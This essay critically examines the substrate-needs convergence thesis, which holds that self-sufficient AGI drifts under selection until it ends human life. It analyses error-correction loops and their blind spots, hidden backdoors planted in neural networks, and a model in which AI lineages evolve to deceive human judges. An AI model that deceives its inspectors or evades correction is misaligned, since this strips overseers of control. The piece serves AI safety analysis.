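# Substrate-needs convergence: can error correction keep pace with selection in AGI?

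## The thesis and the step that error correction must block

Substrate-needs convergence is the thesis that machines able to keep themselves going without people would, over decades to centuries, come to bring about the physical conditions their own hardware and code need, whatever goals their designers gave them. According to the thesis, those conditions would make the Earth unliveable for humans. Forrest Landry, a researcher and philosopher, developed the idea, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research programmes, worked Landry's notes into posts for the field's online forums. Both conclude that nobody should build such machines.

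Landry and Ellen's argument is meant to apply even if an advanced AI starts with the right goals, whereas many worries about such systems are that designers will specify the goals badly or training will instil the wrong ones. In their argument, the danger arises later, as the system replaces worn parts and learns new code. Some of the changed parts will happen to have effects that help them last or multiply, and those parts will become more common. The system counters this drift through error correction, which means noticing harmful changes and undoing them. If correction keeps pace with the drift, a system that was safe at first can remain so.

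### From Landry's notes to a nine-step argument

Landry set out the reasoning in a long series of notes and dialogues. Roman Yen's lay summary of one of them, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, presents it as an argument that aligning AGI from the outside is strictly impossible in the long term. Landry also explained the ideas on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*).

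Ellen was sceptical of the notes at first, put off by the ambiguous prose and the author's confidence. A three-hour call with Landry and many months of probing changed Ellen's mind. After more than ten attempts at a summary, Ellen posted *The Control Problem* in June 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ellen credits all the technical argument to Landry, and left out formal reasoning to keep the post short. Ellen also posted the passage on convergence separately.

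Will Petillo condensed this material in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), and Ellen helped check that the summary was accurate. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true, but had become less sceptical after understanding it better. Petillo set out only to show that the thesis is plausible, though some researchers who work on it think it can be proved.

### Machinery that needs no people

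Ellen defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as self-sufficient learning machinery. It is self-sufficient in that it needs nothing from humans, or from any related form of life, to run, repair and manufacture its own parts. It learns by adjusting the arrangement of those parts according to results that it tracks across many domains. It is machinery because its parts are made of hard artificial materials, which are easier to standardise because they stay stable at the temperatures and pressures people live in. By this definition, a corporation or an economy would be an AGI if it automated its whole chain of production and no longer needed human workers.

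Today's AI models don't meet the definition of AGI, however capable they are, because people still mine the materials, run the chip plants and replace the failed servers. In a follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, Petillo instead describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard and still depend on people for its spare parts. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Petillo's introduction to the series of posts, limits the thesis to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time.

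Self-sufficiency also explains why Ellen treats AGI as a population. Every physical part wears out, so a system that maintains itself has to make replacements, and for that it needs mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. The system persists as a changing collection of connected hardware and code components. Software on standard hardware can do the equivalent of swapping body parts, growing a brain beyond the skull or copying memories into somebody else, so the distinction between one agent and many stops meaning much. Ellen suggests that people tend to picture a single agent with steady preferences because a human, who can do none of these things, is a single agent inside a skin. Petillo accordingly makes no assumption about whether there is one AI or several, how fast AI arrives or how hierarchical its organisation is.

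Petillo illustrates the idea in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* by comparing a self-sufficient AGI to Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who forecasts the course of history and steers it with small nudges. Petillo thinks this comparison is closer than a clever robot that does what it decides to do, or a puppet-master whose swarms of factories and machines obey its commands. Seldon can steer history because chaotic events in his fictional world average out at large scale. Petillo doesn't expect that to happen for an AGI, whose control system would have to act through the machinery it is trying to control.

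None of this shows whether the control system would fail. A human body is also a population of cells, and its immune system suppresses most of those that turn cancerous. Petillo makes this comparison and leaves open whether an AGI would be better or worse than the body at this kind of suppression.

### Selection without a plan

The thesis resembles an older idea, instrumental convergence. Systems that plan toward very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Ellen's example is an AGI that builds more computing hardware to predict the future more accurately. The system represents a goal, works out what would serve it and acts accordingly.

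Substrate-needs convergence requires no such plan. If a component's effects on its surroundings happen to help it last or spread, there will be more of it later, even if it doesn't want to survive or represent anything at all. Ellen objects when critics call this an incentive or a motive, and speaks of "needs" for the same reason. For example, small dinosaurs with hair-like projections on their front legs had no incentive to turn them into feathers for gliding. The projections came to serve a new function because of what they did for the animals that had them.

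Petillo describes the relation slightly differently, as an extension of instrumental convergence. In this account, the AI's goal system places an implicit value on expanding its artificial substrate, which eventually overrides its explicit values wherever they conflict. This is easier to understand, but it blurs a distinction that Ellen's version depends on. Designers could in principle address instrumental convergence by giving the planner goals that rule out harmful means, but good goals don't directly protect against an effect that nobody planned. The system would first have to find the effect and then correct it.

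### The nine steps

Petillo sets the argument out as a chain, using the term ASI, or artificial superintelligence, for a system at the limit of what intelligence can achieve. In paraphrase:

1. Every system, an ASI included, can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and influence its environment only up to a limit.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even an ASI cannot foresee.
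3. Among those effects, some newly learned or newly built subsystems will act to expand more than the ASI intended.
4. Selection favours these subsystems over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Holding this selection back would take more control than any system of any kind can have.
6. Subsystems that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore replace the rest, in growing proportion.
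7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Artificial systems that sustain themselves have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. An ASI will therefore end up expanding until it destroys biological life as a side effect, whatever values it began with.

The opening steps rest on fairly modest assumptions. Sensors pick up noise, every model simplifies, and more intelligence does not remove either problem. A critic could dispute step 3 by arguing that unforeseen effects will never produce subsystems that seek growth for its own sake. If they sometimes do, step 4 is close to ordinary natural selection.

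But this shows only that control will be imperfect and that something will push against it. Many imperfectly controlled systems stay within safe limits for as long as people need them to. To conclude that the original goals will be steadily replaced, one must also show that safety requires more control than is possible. Step 5 is the assertion that it does. Petillo calls the gap a difference in kind and says that proving it is beyond the scope of the post.

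Ellen and other commenters on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* called step 5 the main crux. One critic pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and expected a superintelligence to do better. Petillo replied that this amounted to rejecting step 5, and conceded that the conclusion does not hold if step 5 is false. *Lenses of Control* narrows the dispute further to how much control is needed. Petillo writes there that sceptics mostly expect the errors in an AI system to stay small, which would make correcting them manageable.

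Another reader asked for a link to the proof. Ellen replied that the formal reasoning uses unfamiliar language and that there is no point in moving on to it until people have grasped the premises, which in Ellen's experience takes long conversations. The material may be that hard, but readers still have to take the decisive premise on trust.

### Why drift would be dangerous

The danger to people comes from the conditions a machine's parts need. The machine could drift far from its original goals without harming anyone. Ellen's example is temperature. Manufacturers melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C, while finished circuits lose less energy to electrical resistance when they are cold. Such heat would burn a human body, and temperatures below freezing would turn the water in its cells to ice. People need something near room temperature throughout their lives because their bodies depend on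 continuous organic chemistry. Hardware tolerates a far wider range because its materials barely react under ordinary conditions.

Ellen adds that the example is partly misleading because a machine can measure temperature and control it locally. The argument concerns the countless other conditions that artificial parts would come to need, most of which the system doesn't monitor. Chip plants and towns already exist side by side, with the furnace heat contained behind walls. Different needs lead to conflict only if the machinery keeps expanding and its side effects escape correction, so the argument again depends on step 5.

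Humans also damage their environment, but Petillo argues that they differ from machines on another substrate because they depend on the biosphere. When people degrade it they suffer, which pushes them back toward restraint, even if late and unevenly. The machines would not face that pressure. Landry makes a related argument about metabolism, that two kinds of agent stay aligned over time only to the degree that they draw on the world in the same way.

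One objection is that the machines might leave some of the biosphere alone once its last pockets were hardly worth consuming. Petillo replies that the sceptic must explain why any region would stay off limits, given that selection acts on every part of the system all the time. Shifting the burden of proof in this way may be enough to make extinction plausible, but showing that it is certain requires a positive reason why no region could stay protected.

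### Changing substrate or leaving Earth

If the conflict comes from artificial parts, an AI might avoid it by giving them up. One LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI that understood the danger could copy itself onto biological computers or nanobots, and would have every reason to if it cared about people. Ellen replied that if the new substrate resembled living tissue at every level, from proteins to cells, it would no longer be artificial and the thesis would not cover it, though Ellen doubts that it would have the abilities the commenter imagined. If it consisted of standardised components, Ellen argued, the original argument would still apply. Petillo later asked about creatures that laboratories might engineer to do the work of advanced AI. Ellen accepted that the thesis would not apply to them, or would apply "only to a limited extent", unless they uploaded their minds onto networked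 machinery.

This reply limits the thesis more than it might seem to, because it ties the danger to artificial materials. A highly intelligent system built from something else could escape it. Ellen doubts the abilities of such a system but gives no argument for this in the exchange. The remaining practical question is whether an artificial system could complete the change before it lost control of its own parts.

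Another commenter asked why machines would need to ruin the Earth when they have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replies that leaving would take a collective decision, which a population of components does not make, just as an invasive species in Australia cannot decide to move to another island. Some machines might go, but leaving takes a lot of resources, and selection would favour those that stayed near existing mines and factories. Ellen thinks even a remnant that stayed for a few more decades would be enough to end human civilisation. Petillo adds that leaving makes sense for a lone robot but not much for a system spread across the planet's infrastructure, which could develop the Earth and other places at once.

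The commenter asked why nobody could teach a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth, given that parents can toilet-train an infant. Ellen replied that infants depend on adults, descend from ancestors who benefited from listening to adults, and do only local damage when they lapse. AGI would have no such dependence, and its lapses could affect the whole planet. These differences are real and explain why restraint would not arise by itself, but they do not show that engineers could not build it in. Another proposal was that an aligned AI could keep most of its infrastructure on other planets and guard the inhabited ones from a distance. Ellen objected that this assumes the AI can stay aligned, which is the point in dispute. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Ellen's own picture of a population that cannot coordinate, which assumes that central control has already failed.

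### No guarantee, or certain extinction

Ellen makes two claims. Let *p(t)* be the probability that AGI has caused human extinction by time *t*, given that it has come to exist and persisted in some form. The weaker claim, which Ellen calls uncontainability, is that no method can soundly guarantee that *p(t)* stays below an acceptable ceiling over the long term. The stronger claim, convergence, is that *p(t)* approaches 1 over time and that no design could prevent this.

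Convergence is the stronger claim and implies uncontainability, because a probability that approaches certainty eventually exceeds any limit set below certainty. A risk might also be low yet impossible to bound with confidence, as could easily happen with a machine too complex to analyse, so uncontainability does not imply convergence. Limits on prediction and verification may therefore be enough for uncontainability, while convergence needs step 5 and the later steps. Ellen knew of three AGI safety researchers who had written about specific forms of impossibility, and all three had argued for versions of uncontainability.

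The stronger claim also leaves the timing open. A probability can approach 1 over a century or a billion years. One commenter suspected that the proof relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens, but Petillo denied this. Ellen puts the relevant period at decades to centuries, and Landry estimates that selection among the machine's components would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Landry's figure is a separate estimate of speed, which a proof of eventual convergence would not establish.

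Ellen thinks the weaker claim is enough to guide policy, because if nobody can put an upper bound on the risk of extinction, precaution rules out building AGI or getting close to it. When a critic objected that the considerations showed at most a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility, Ellen replied that a practical impossibility would also justify restricting AI development.

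## How the correction loop works and what it misses

Landry and Ellen say that one system controls another when it can steer the other into the states it aims for. *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that controlling a fully autonomous AI means tracking effects inside the machine and then correcting them outside it. Landry assumes that any method of keeping an AI aligned will resemble error correction.

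The loop has to meet only a minimal standard of safety. *Limits to Control* defines an AI as safe if the conditions its operations cause stay within the range that humans need to survive. Many mistakes would not breach that standard, so the loop has to correct only the effects that could push conditions out of that range.

### Four stages

*The Control Problem* describes a loop of detecting, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting. Modelling and simulating are similar enough to treat as one stage. Suppose an AI runs a chip plant that is leaking a solvent into a town's groundwater.

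Detection turns physical signals into sensor readings. This is easy if the AI has a suitable probe in the town's well. Ellen worries that sensors sit at particular points while effects spread widely. Noise can drown out a faint signal before it reaches a sensor, and some changes are too small for any instrument to register. The machine also loses detail when it compresses readings for storage. A solvent that nothing tests for would not appear in the data.

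The AI uses the readings to build a model of its surroundings and runs it forward, perhaps to predict where the solvent will be in ten years. Ellen argues that the model must leave things out because the machinery is only part of a larger and more complicated world. The model also can't fully represent the machinery's future, since the AI will learn new code from inputs it has not yet received. Some processes have no shortcut to the result, so the AI would have to compute every step, and the real process might finish first.

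The AI then compares the predicted effects with its internal values to decide which effects need correcting. This means putting unlike things on a common scale, such as a small risk to the town's health and a shortage of chips for hospitals. Ellen doubts that any set of dimensions can capture every actual effect, and points out that choosing the values means taking sides in moral disagreements. Ellen also cites the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Finding an exact solution becomes very hard as the number of items grows. This is weak evidence, because fast methods find nearly optimal answers, and keeping people alive does not require a perfect ranking of effects.

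Correction turns the decision into action through valves, pumps, robots or changes to code. Like sensors, these act locally, and by the time they act the solvent may have spread. Ellen emphasises the delay, because inspecting all the code that might run next takes many processor cycles, and code already running can have effects outside the machine in the meantime. The AI can't pause everything while it checks, because the checking software runs on the same machinery. Each correction also changes what the sensors will measure next, and so what the AI learns.

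Ellen presents most of these limits as questions for academics, such as how much of a widely spread effect local sensors pick up. *The Control Problem* refers to dozens of impossibility results that seem relevant, but does not use them to calculate how much an AGI would miss. A loop can also miss a great deal and still work. A thermostat has one sensor and no model of draughts or sunlight, yet it keeps a room warm because anything that cools the room changes the temperature it measures. An AI that monitored human health closely could likewise detect a poison before it knew the source, although it would have to detect it early enough to act.

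### How the losses multiply

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argues that safety requires every stage to work, and that all of them fail. But he supports this with the weaker claim that it is not *always* possible to know a system's inputs completely, predict its outputs or constrain its behaviour. Like the opening steps of Petillo's chain, this shows only that control is incomplete.

Ellen adds that the losses compound from one stage to the next. The loop corrects an effect only if the effect gets through all four stages. If the stages handle shares *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ of the relevant effects that reach them, one pass corrects a share *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄. As an illustration, if each stage handles 90%, one pass corrects 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and misses about 34%.

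But the loop runs repeatedly. If misses are independent, so that an effect missed once has the same chance of being corrected on the next pass, the share corrected after *k* passes is 1 − 0.344ᵏ. That is about 96% after three passes and more than 99.99% after ten. Multiplying probabilities within a pass therefore can't support Ellen's conclusion by itself, because the chance of a miss is also multiplied across passes, which shrinks it.

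The outcome is different if the loop misses the same effects every time. Suppose no sensor registers the 10% of effects lost at detection. Of the remaining effects, each pass corrects 0.9³, or about 73%, and misses about 27%. The total share corrected after *k* passes is 0.9 × (1 − 0.271ᵏ), which is about 88% after three passes and never exceeds 90%. Landry and Ellen's argument depends on persistent blind spots like this one.

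The risk also depends on which effects go undetected. An effect that no sensor ever registers, even through its consequences, is unlikely to kill many people, because deaths are easy to detect. The dangerous effects would be those that stay hidden until nobody can reverse them, and the calculation doesn't estimate how common those are. It also assumes a fixed list of effects, but a self-modifying machine would keep adding new ones. Undetected variants among its parts could also spread.

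### When small errors grow

How much a missed effect matters depends on whether it fades or grows. Ellen expects small disturbances in an AGI's interactions with the world to grow into much larger changes. Petillo illustrates the difference in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* with a gas and three orbiting bodies. Gas molecules in a closed container move chaotically, but the pressure is predictable because their movements average out. Three orbiting bodies are easy to simulate, but small inaccuracies grow exponentially, so the simulation soon departs from reality. Petillo thinks the detail an AI's model needs depends on which of these the world resembles more.

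In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where *t* is time and λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, which takes about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Because this time depends on the logarithm of δ, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 6.9/λ, however good the instruments already were. This is a strong reason to think that even a superintelligence could not foresee all the distant effects of its actions.

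A correction loop doesn't require accurate predictions that far ahead, though. It measures again on every pass, so the error starts small each time. If the passes are frequent enough and the corrections strong enough, the loop can hold an unstable system in place. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, follows an orbit that is unstable under the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and its operators keep it there by firing the thrusters briefly every few weeks. Errors compound there much as they do in Petillo's example, but the operators can measure the drift, know where the telescope should be and can push it back.

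Petillo doubts that an AGI would be in such a favourable position. In the comparison with Hari Seldon, Petillo argues that nudges would be too weak to keep the world on a predictable course, while shoves would have even greater unintended consequences. The worry is reasonable for a machine that acts on the whole planet, but Petillo does not estimate how large those consequences would be.

Chaotic systems can also stay within limits. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but it will probably fall within a familiar range. Human survival depends more on the range of conditions than on their exact path. Chaos can prevent the AI from predicting that path, but it is no reason to expect conditions to keep moving in a direction that kills people. Landry and Ellen attribute that direction to selection.

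### The Boeing door

The commenter who pointed to people's success with complicated systems accepted that some error is nearly inevitable, but argued that small errors need not add up because operators can cancel them early by working well below their limits and adding backups. Ellen agreed that redundancy works well in aviation, but noted that an aircraft's code is not constantly changing.

Landry replied with the case of a Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight. Boeing and the US aviation regulator both had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier crashes of Max aircraft had already led to closer scrutiny. Landry imagined a worker who is distracted by a text message and forgets the bolts, and an inspector who has just had a painful conversation with a girlfriend and never checks them. Landry argued that control fails where nobody thought to look, usually at a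 different level of detail from the one people are watching.

Landry distinguishes between getting a model right and choosing the right things to model. Engineers can improve their model of how bolts hold a door, but first they have to decide whether the inspector's private life belongs in it. Adding another layer of supervision doesn't solve this, because the supervisors also have to decide what is relevant. In ordinary engineering, the unknowns shrink as people learn more, but Landry thinks they would not for an ASI, because the system itself keeps learning and changing.

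The door failure shows that good procedures sometimes fail, which the commenter had already accepted, but not that failures become more frequent or add up to a general loss of control. Correction resumed afterwards, when the regulator grounded similar aircraft and airlines checked their bolts. A failure that killed everyone would allow no second attempt, so an AGI would have to do better than the aviation industry. Landry's point about learning is stronger than the door example because it gives a reason why success with aircraft might not carry over to AGI.

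Ellen makes a related point about the Wright brothers. They could have tested whether the risk of a crash was acceptably low, but they could not have guaranteed that aeroplanes, including every later design, would be safe for society. They could not have foreseen that aircraft would carry nuclear bombs. Engineers get their best results with local failures that they can define and test, while an AGI would have to control its effects on the whole world.

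### Rice's theorem

Landry's most mathematical argument concerns prediction and uses Rice's theorem, which applies to properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever produces a certain forbidden output. To find out whether program *P* stops on input *x*, we could write a new program that silently runs *P* on *x* and then produces the forbidden output. The new program produces that output exactly when *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker can't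 exist.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry illustrates the theorem with a message from an alien civilisation. People want to know whether reading it would harm them, much as a virus scanner checks a document for malicious code. No algorithm can answer this for every possible message. Landry treats an AI as code and alignment as a property of that code, and concludes that predicting what an AI will do is impossible even in principle.

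This goes further than the theorem does. No checker works for every program, but people can prove things about particular programs and can design programs to make the proof easier. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial alignment function. It also argues that people can construct a set of provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. If every operation preserves a property, any program that starts with the property and uses only those operations will keep it.

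A cautious checker could approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety and reject everything else, including many safe programs. An AGI that screened its new code this way would lose some useful improvements, but it would not have to solve an undecidable problem.

Landry denies that the argument demands perfect prediction. In a reply to another commenter, Landry claims that no program can determine in a useful amount of time, even approximately, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property. Landry argues that an AGI counts as an arbitrary program because neither people nor the AGI can predict what it will learn. But Rice's theorem does not cover approximate answers, so this stronger claim needs its own proof. Unpredictable learning also doesn't make the whole system arbitrary. For example, the designers of an operating system can prove that it confines each program to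 its own memory, even programs they have never seen, provided that the hardware works as specified.

A defender of Landry could answer that an AGI able to rewrite any part of itself could also rewrite the part that confines it, and that ruling this out would make it less general. The dispute would then be about how much freedom to change a self-sufficient machine needs, which Rice's theorem does not settle. Proofs about code are also incomplete because human survival depends on what hardware does to air, water and soil. A program can provably meet its specification even if the specification omits, for example, solvent leaking into groundwater. One critic read a proposal for research by Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, and guessed that the work would yield something like Rice's theorem, with only slight relevance to AI.

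### A goal without a loop

Another objection is that an AI with the right goal would not need a correction loop. A commenter on *The Control Problem* proposed giving the AI a formally specified goal that would keep its meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changed, then letting the AI pursue it. The proposal relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. If "diamond" is such a concept, a more advanced AI will still mean the same thing by it. The commenter saw little point in people trying to control a rapidly improving AI, and expected a capable, aligned AI to keep its successors aligned.

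Ellen asked for an example of an alignment method that works in practice without feedback. She also argued that natural abstractions are "leaky", because they leave out details of the things they describe. The concept of a circle, for example, does not match the exact shape of any real wheel. An AI could keep a stable definition of its goal and still fail to foresee how its hardware affects its surroundings. Those effects would influence what code it learns and which of its parts last. Landry adds that the missing details can be important, because chaotic processes can amplify changes too small to measure.

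Ellen is right that an AI with a stable goal still needs feedback. If it wants to protect people, it has to find out how they are doing and respond. The commenter seemed to accept this, later predicting that AIs would be capable of "competent error correction". Under the proposal, humans would no longer correct the AI, but it would still correct itself. In a variant from the Effective Altruism Forum, the first AI never needs feedback from the world because it acts only once, to design an extremely robust successor. The successor would still have to operate in the world, and the commenter expected error-correcting codes to keep it from becoming corrupted.

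Leaky abstractions don't guarantee failure. Real wheels roll well enough because manufacturers keep them close to circular and can measure how far each one deviates. Ellen's answer would defeat the proposal only if the details that an AI's concepts leave out included effects that could end human life and that no later measurement would reveal in time.

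## How selection would act on code and hardware

Landry and Ellen expect the effects that a correction loop misses to build up in one direction, because selection favours whatever helps components last or multiply. Without selection, these effects could push conditions in any direction, and many would cancel out.

### The conditions for selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, some variants must survive or reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit the traits that make the difference. These conditions don't require genes or living tissue. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet all three and will therefore tend to become selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI could meet the conditions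 but do not think selfishness follows.

A self-sufficient AGI's code and hardware would vary a lot. The AGI would keep learning new code from inputs that nobody can list in advance. It would replace worn parts with slightly different ones, since no two chips are identical at the microscopic scale. It would also connect old components in new ways, which can change their effects even if the components stay the same. Some variants would last longer or multiply faster than others. For example, one program might come to run on more servers than another, or the factories might make more of one chip design.

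Inheritance is less certain for hardware than for software. When the system copies its software, it copies any changes too. But a flaw that happens to make a chip last longer will not appear in later chips unless it changes how the factory makes them. Ellen counts microscopic changes in hardware as a source of variation, but most of them would disappear with the part that carries them. Chip designs, factory settings and the machines that build other machines are better candidates for selection.

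Most research on AI evolution concerns whole systems. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats trained models and their lineages as what evolves, and training within one model as a kind of development. Landry and Ellen instead apply selection to smaller parts of a system. One commenter doubted that selection could start inside a single AI, because it would have no competitors. Ellen replied that selection happens inside a single human body, among viruses, cancer cells and stretches of DNA that copy themselves along the genome. In all these cases, though, the parts can multiply outside the body's control. An AGI would face the same problem only if some of its parts could too.

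The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, makes the conditions more precise. Let *z* be some measurable trait, such as how much electricity a component draws, and let *f* be the number of copies that a component leaves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses this form:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

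Here ⟨*f*⟩ is the average number of copies, *z*′ is the expected trait of a component's copies, and the last average gives more weight to components that leave more copies. The covariance measures selection. If power-hungry components leave more copies, average power consumption rises even when every copy is perfect. The other term measures changes introduced by copying, so perfect copying makes it zero. But the covariance is guaranteed to be zero only when the components no longer differ in the trait or in how many copies they leave.

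### Co-option

Evolution is usually slow because it has to build new functions in small steps. Ellen expects an AGI's variants to skip much of this work through co-option, the reuse of existing functions. The main example is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that reproduces in cats. When a rat swallows the parasite, some of its cells travel to the rat's brain and alter the circuits involved in fear. The rat then finds the smell of cat urine attractive, approaches it and is more likely to be eaten by a cat. The parasite doesn't need to evolve legs or a sense of smell because it changes how the rat uses its own.

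Ellen uses the parasite to answer the intuition that a highly intelligent system would track down any small invader. Rats are far more capable than single cells, and people are more capable than rats, yet by Ellen's figure the parasite infects about 30% of people. An AGI would contain many useful functions from the start, some built by engineers and others learned from its training data.

Ellen also points out a flaw in the analogy. A parasite harms its host, whereas a variant that took over some function of an AGI might help the other components multiply. Ellen says humans would be the parasites on the components, because they restrain the machinery for their own benefit. Selection would remove the safeguards humans install, which would resemble a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

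The selection argument is a serious reason to doubt that safeguards would last, but it assumes that components do better without them. A checking system that catches threats to people would probably also catch faults that would wreck the chip factories the components need. Selection would act mainly against the parts of the system that protect only humans, and designers could try to make those parts hard to separate from the rest.

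### The 500-year estimate

Ellen contrasts Landry's estimate of less than 500 years with the roughly 3.7 billion years between the first carbon-based life and the mass extinction humans are now causing. Besides the ready-made functions, Ellen gives three reasons for the difference. Code can spread across standardised hardware while moving very little matter. Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, while humans take decades to reproduce. Machines also need conditions further from the Earth's present state than living things do, so they would change the planet more.

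Ellen gives no calculation that derives the 500-year figure from these reasons. The large gap in conditions explains why the changes would be harmful, but it could also mean that they take longer. Standardisation makes code easier to spread, but it also makes copies that differ from the standard easier to spot.

A calculation shows that this speed is possible, though. Suppose one in a million components is a variant that leaves 5% more copies per cycle than the others. If nothing removes it, it makes up half the population after about 283 cycles, or about 24 years at one cycle a month. So 500 years could be ample for a variant with a steady, unchecked advantage. The estimate depends on how often such variants arise, whether they escape correction and how much harm they do, and nobody has measured any of these.

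### Variants that correction cannot detect

Ellen argues that error correction makes the problem worse in one respect, because it removes the variants whose harmful effects it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to grow in influence. A better detector would not end this, because the surviving variants would be the ones it misses.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmful variants are undetectable. If correction removes 99% of the other 990, about 10 of those remain, and the undetectable share rises from 1% to about half. But there are still only 10 undetectable variants, and the total has fallen from 1,000 to about 20, so the system is much safer for now. The danger comes later, if the survivors multiply and replace the variants that correction removed.

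A variant can spread despite correction only if its copying advantage more than offsets the copies removed. Suppose its rivals' numbers stay constant, and it leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one of theirs. If correction removes a fraction *r* of its copies each cycle, its numbers change by a factor of (1 + *s*)(1 − *r*), so it dies out if *r* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). A variant with a 5% advantage therefore dies out if correction removes more than about 4.8% of its copies each cycle, which even a detector that misses nine copies in ten would achieve. If the variant instead doubled its numbers every cycle, correction would have to remove more than half its copies.

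The calculation favours correction as long as the detector catches at least some copies of every harmful variant. Correction gives no protection against a variant that the detector always misses, because *r* is then zero and any advantage is enough for the variant to spread. Ellen cites a result in cryptography as evidence that such variants can exist. Someone who controls a neural network's training can plant a flaw so well hidden that an inspector with full access to the network cannot feasibly find any input that reveals it. But selection would have to produce something similar without a skilled adversary to design it, and a flaw that never affects anything gains no copies from being hidden.

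Malaria parasites are a measured case of selection for escaping detection. Common rapid tests in Africa detect a protein called HRP2, which most parasites of the deadliest malaria species produce. The tests can miss parasites that have lost the gene for it, so their hosts may go untreated and infect more mosquitoes. Sindew Feleke, Emily Reichert and colleagues studied 12,572 people along Ethiopia's borders and estimated in 2021 that such tests would miss 9.7% of infections with this species because of the missing gene. One deletion had recently spread through every region they sampled, which they attributed to the policy of testing people before treating them.

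This is very close to what Ellen describes. But the researchers could find the missing parasites with other methods, including genetic tests. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests once the usual ones miss more than 5% of cases in this way. Because one detector can easily find a variant that another misses, Ellen's argument is strongest where every available detector misses the same variants.

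An AI variant might also escape by misleading its inspectors. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If deceiving the human judges gives a lineage more computing power than its real ability would, and fitness reaches its maximum under selection, the population evolves both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AIs and changes in human behaviour, so it cannot predict how a contest between deceivers and inspectors would develop.

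### Copying without errors

A more basic objection is that computers can copy information so reliably that selection has no variation to act on. One commenter who was interested in the thesis argued that noise affects all information, but coding can make errors as rare as anyone likes.

The simplest error-correcting code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of flipping between checks. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two of the three copies flip, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in a trillion. For a one-gigabyte file, the vote reduces the expected number of errors per check from 8,000 to about 0.02. Five copies would reduce it to less than one ten-millionth. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they should not all be on the same disk.

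Living things also correct copying errors, but less thoroughly. Boudry and Friederich report that DNA copying goes wrong about once in 100,000 letters before repair, and that the final error rate in complex cells is generally no more than one in ten billion. Life still evolves because genomes are long and populations are large. They note that most computer viruses, by contrast, multiply without variation and so barely evolve.

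Another commenter proposed that a large population of AI copies could keep comparing all their software and switch off any copy that had changed. They could do this with few resources by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from files, because a random change to a file almost always changes a good checksum. The commenter expected an AI protected this way to remain uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe.

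Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that cumulative evolution needs faithful inheritance and substantial variation over many generations, and that self-copying things do not automatically have both. Designers of tiny self-copying machines could encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, producing a machine that doesn't work instead of a slightly different one. Ellen objects that Yudkowsky considers only small mutations and overlooks co-option. Encryption keeps the blueprint the same, but it does not stop a working machine from having new effects in new surroundings.

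Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values without loss and pursue it for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Institutions run by such an AI could store the original system and consult it whenever they suspected that later versions had drifted.

### What the codes leave out

Ellen accepts that error-correcting codes can protect stored bits but denies that this protection extends to everything built on them. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum relied on such codes to protect a robust successor AI, Ellen replied that this gave the codes "a magical quality". Errors become harder to define at each level above the stored bits. Engineers keep redundant copies because bits flip on a disk, and they add checksums because data gets distorted on its way through a network. A malicious program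 can arrive with every bit intact, so they also need virus scanners, which work quite differently. A neural network can learn harmful behaviour from data that passes all these checks.

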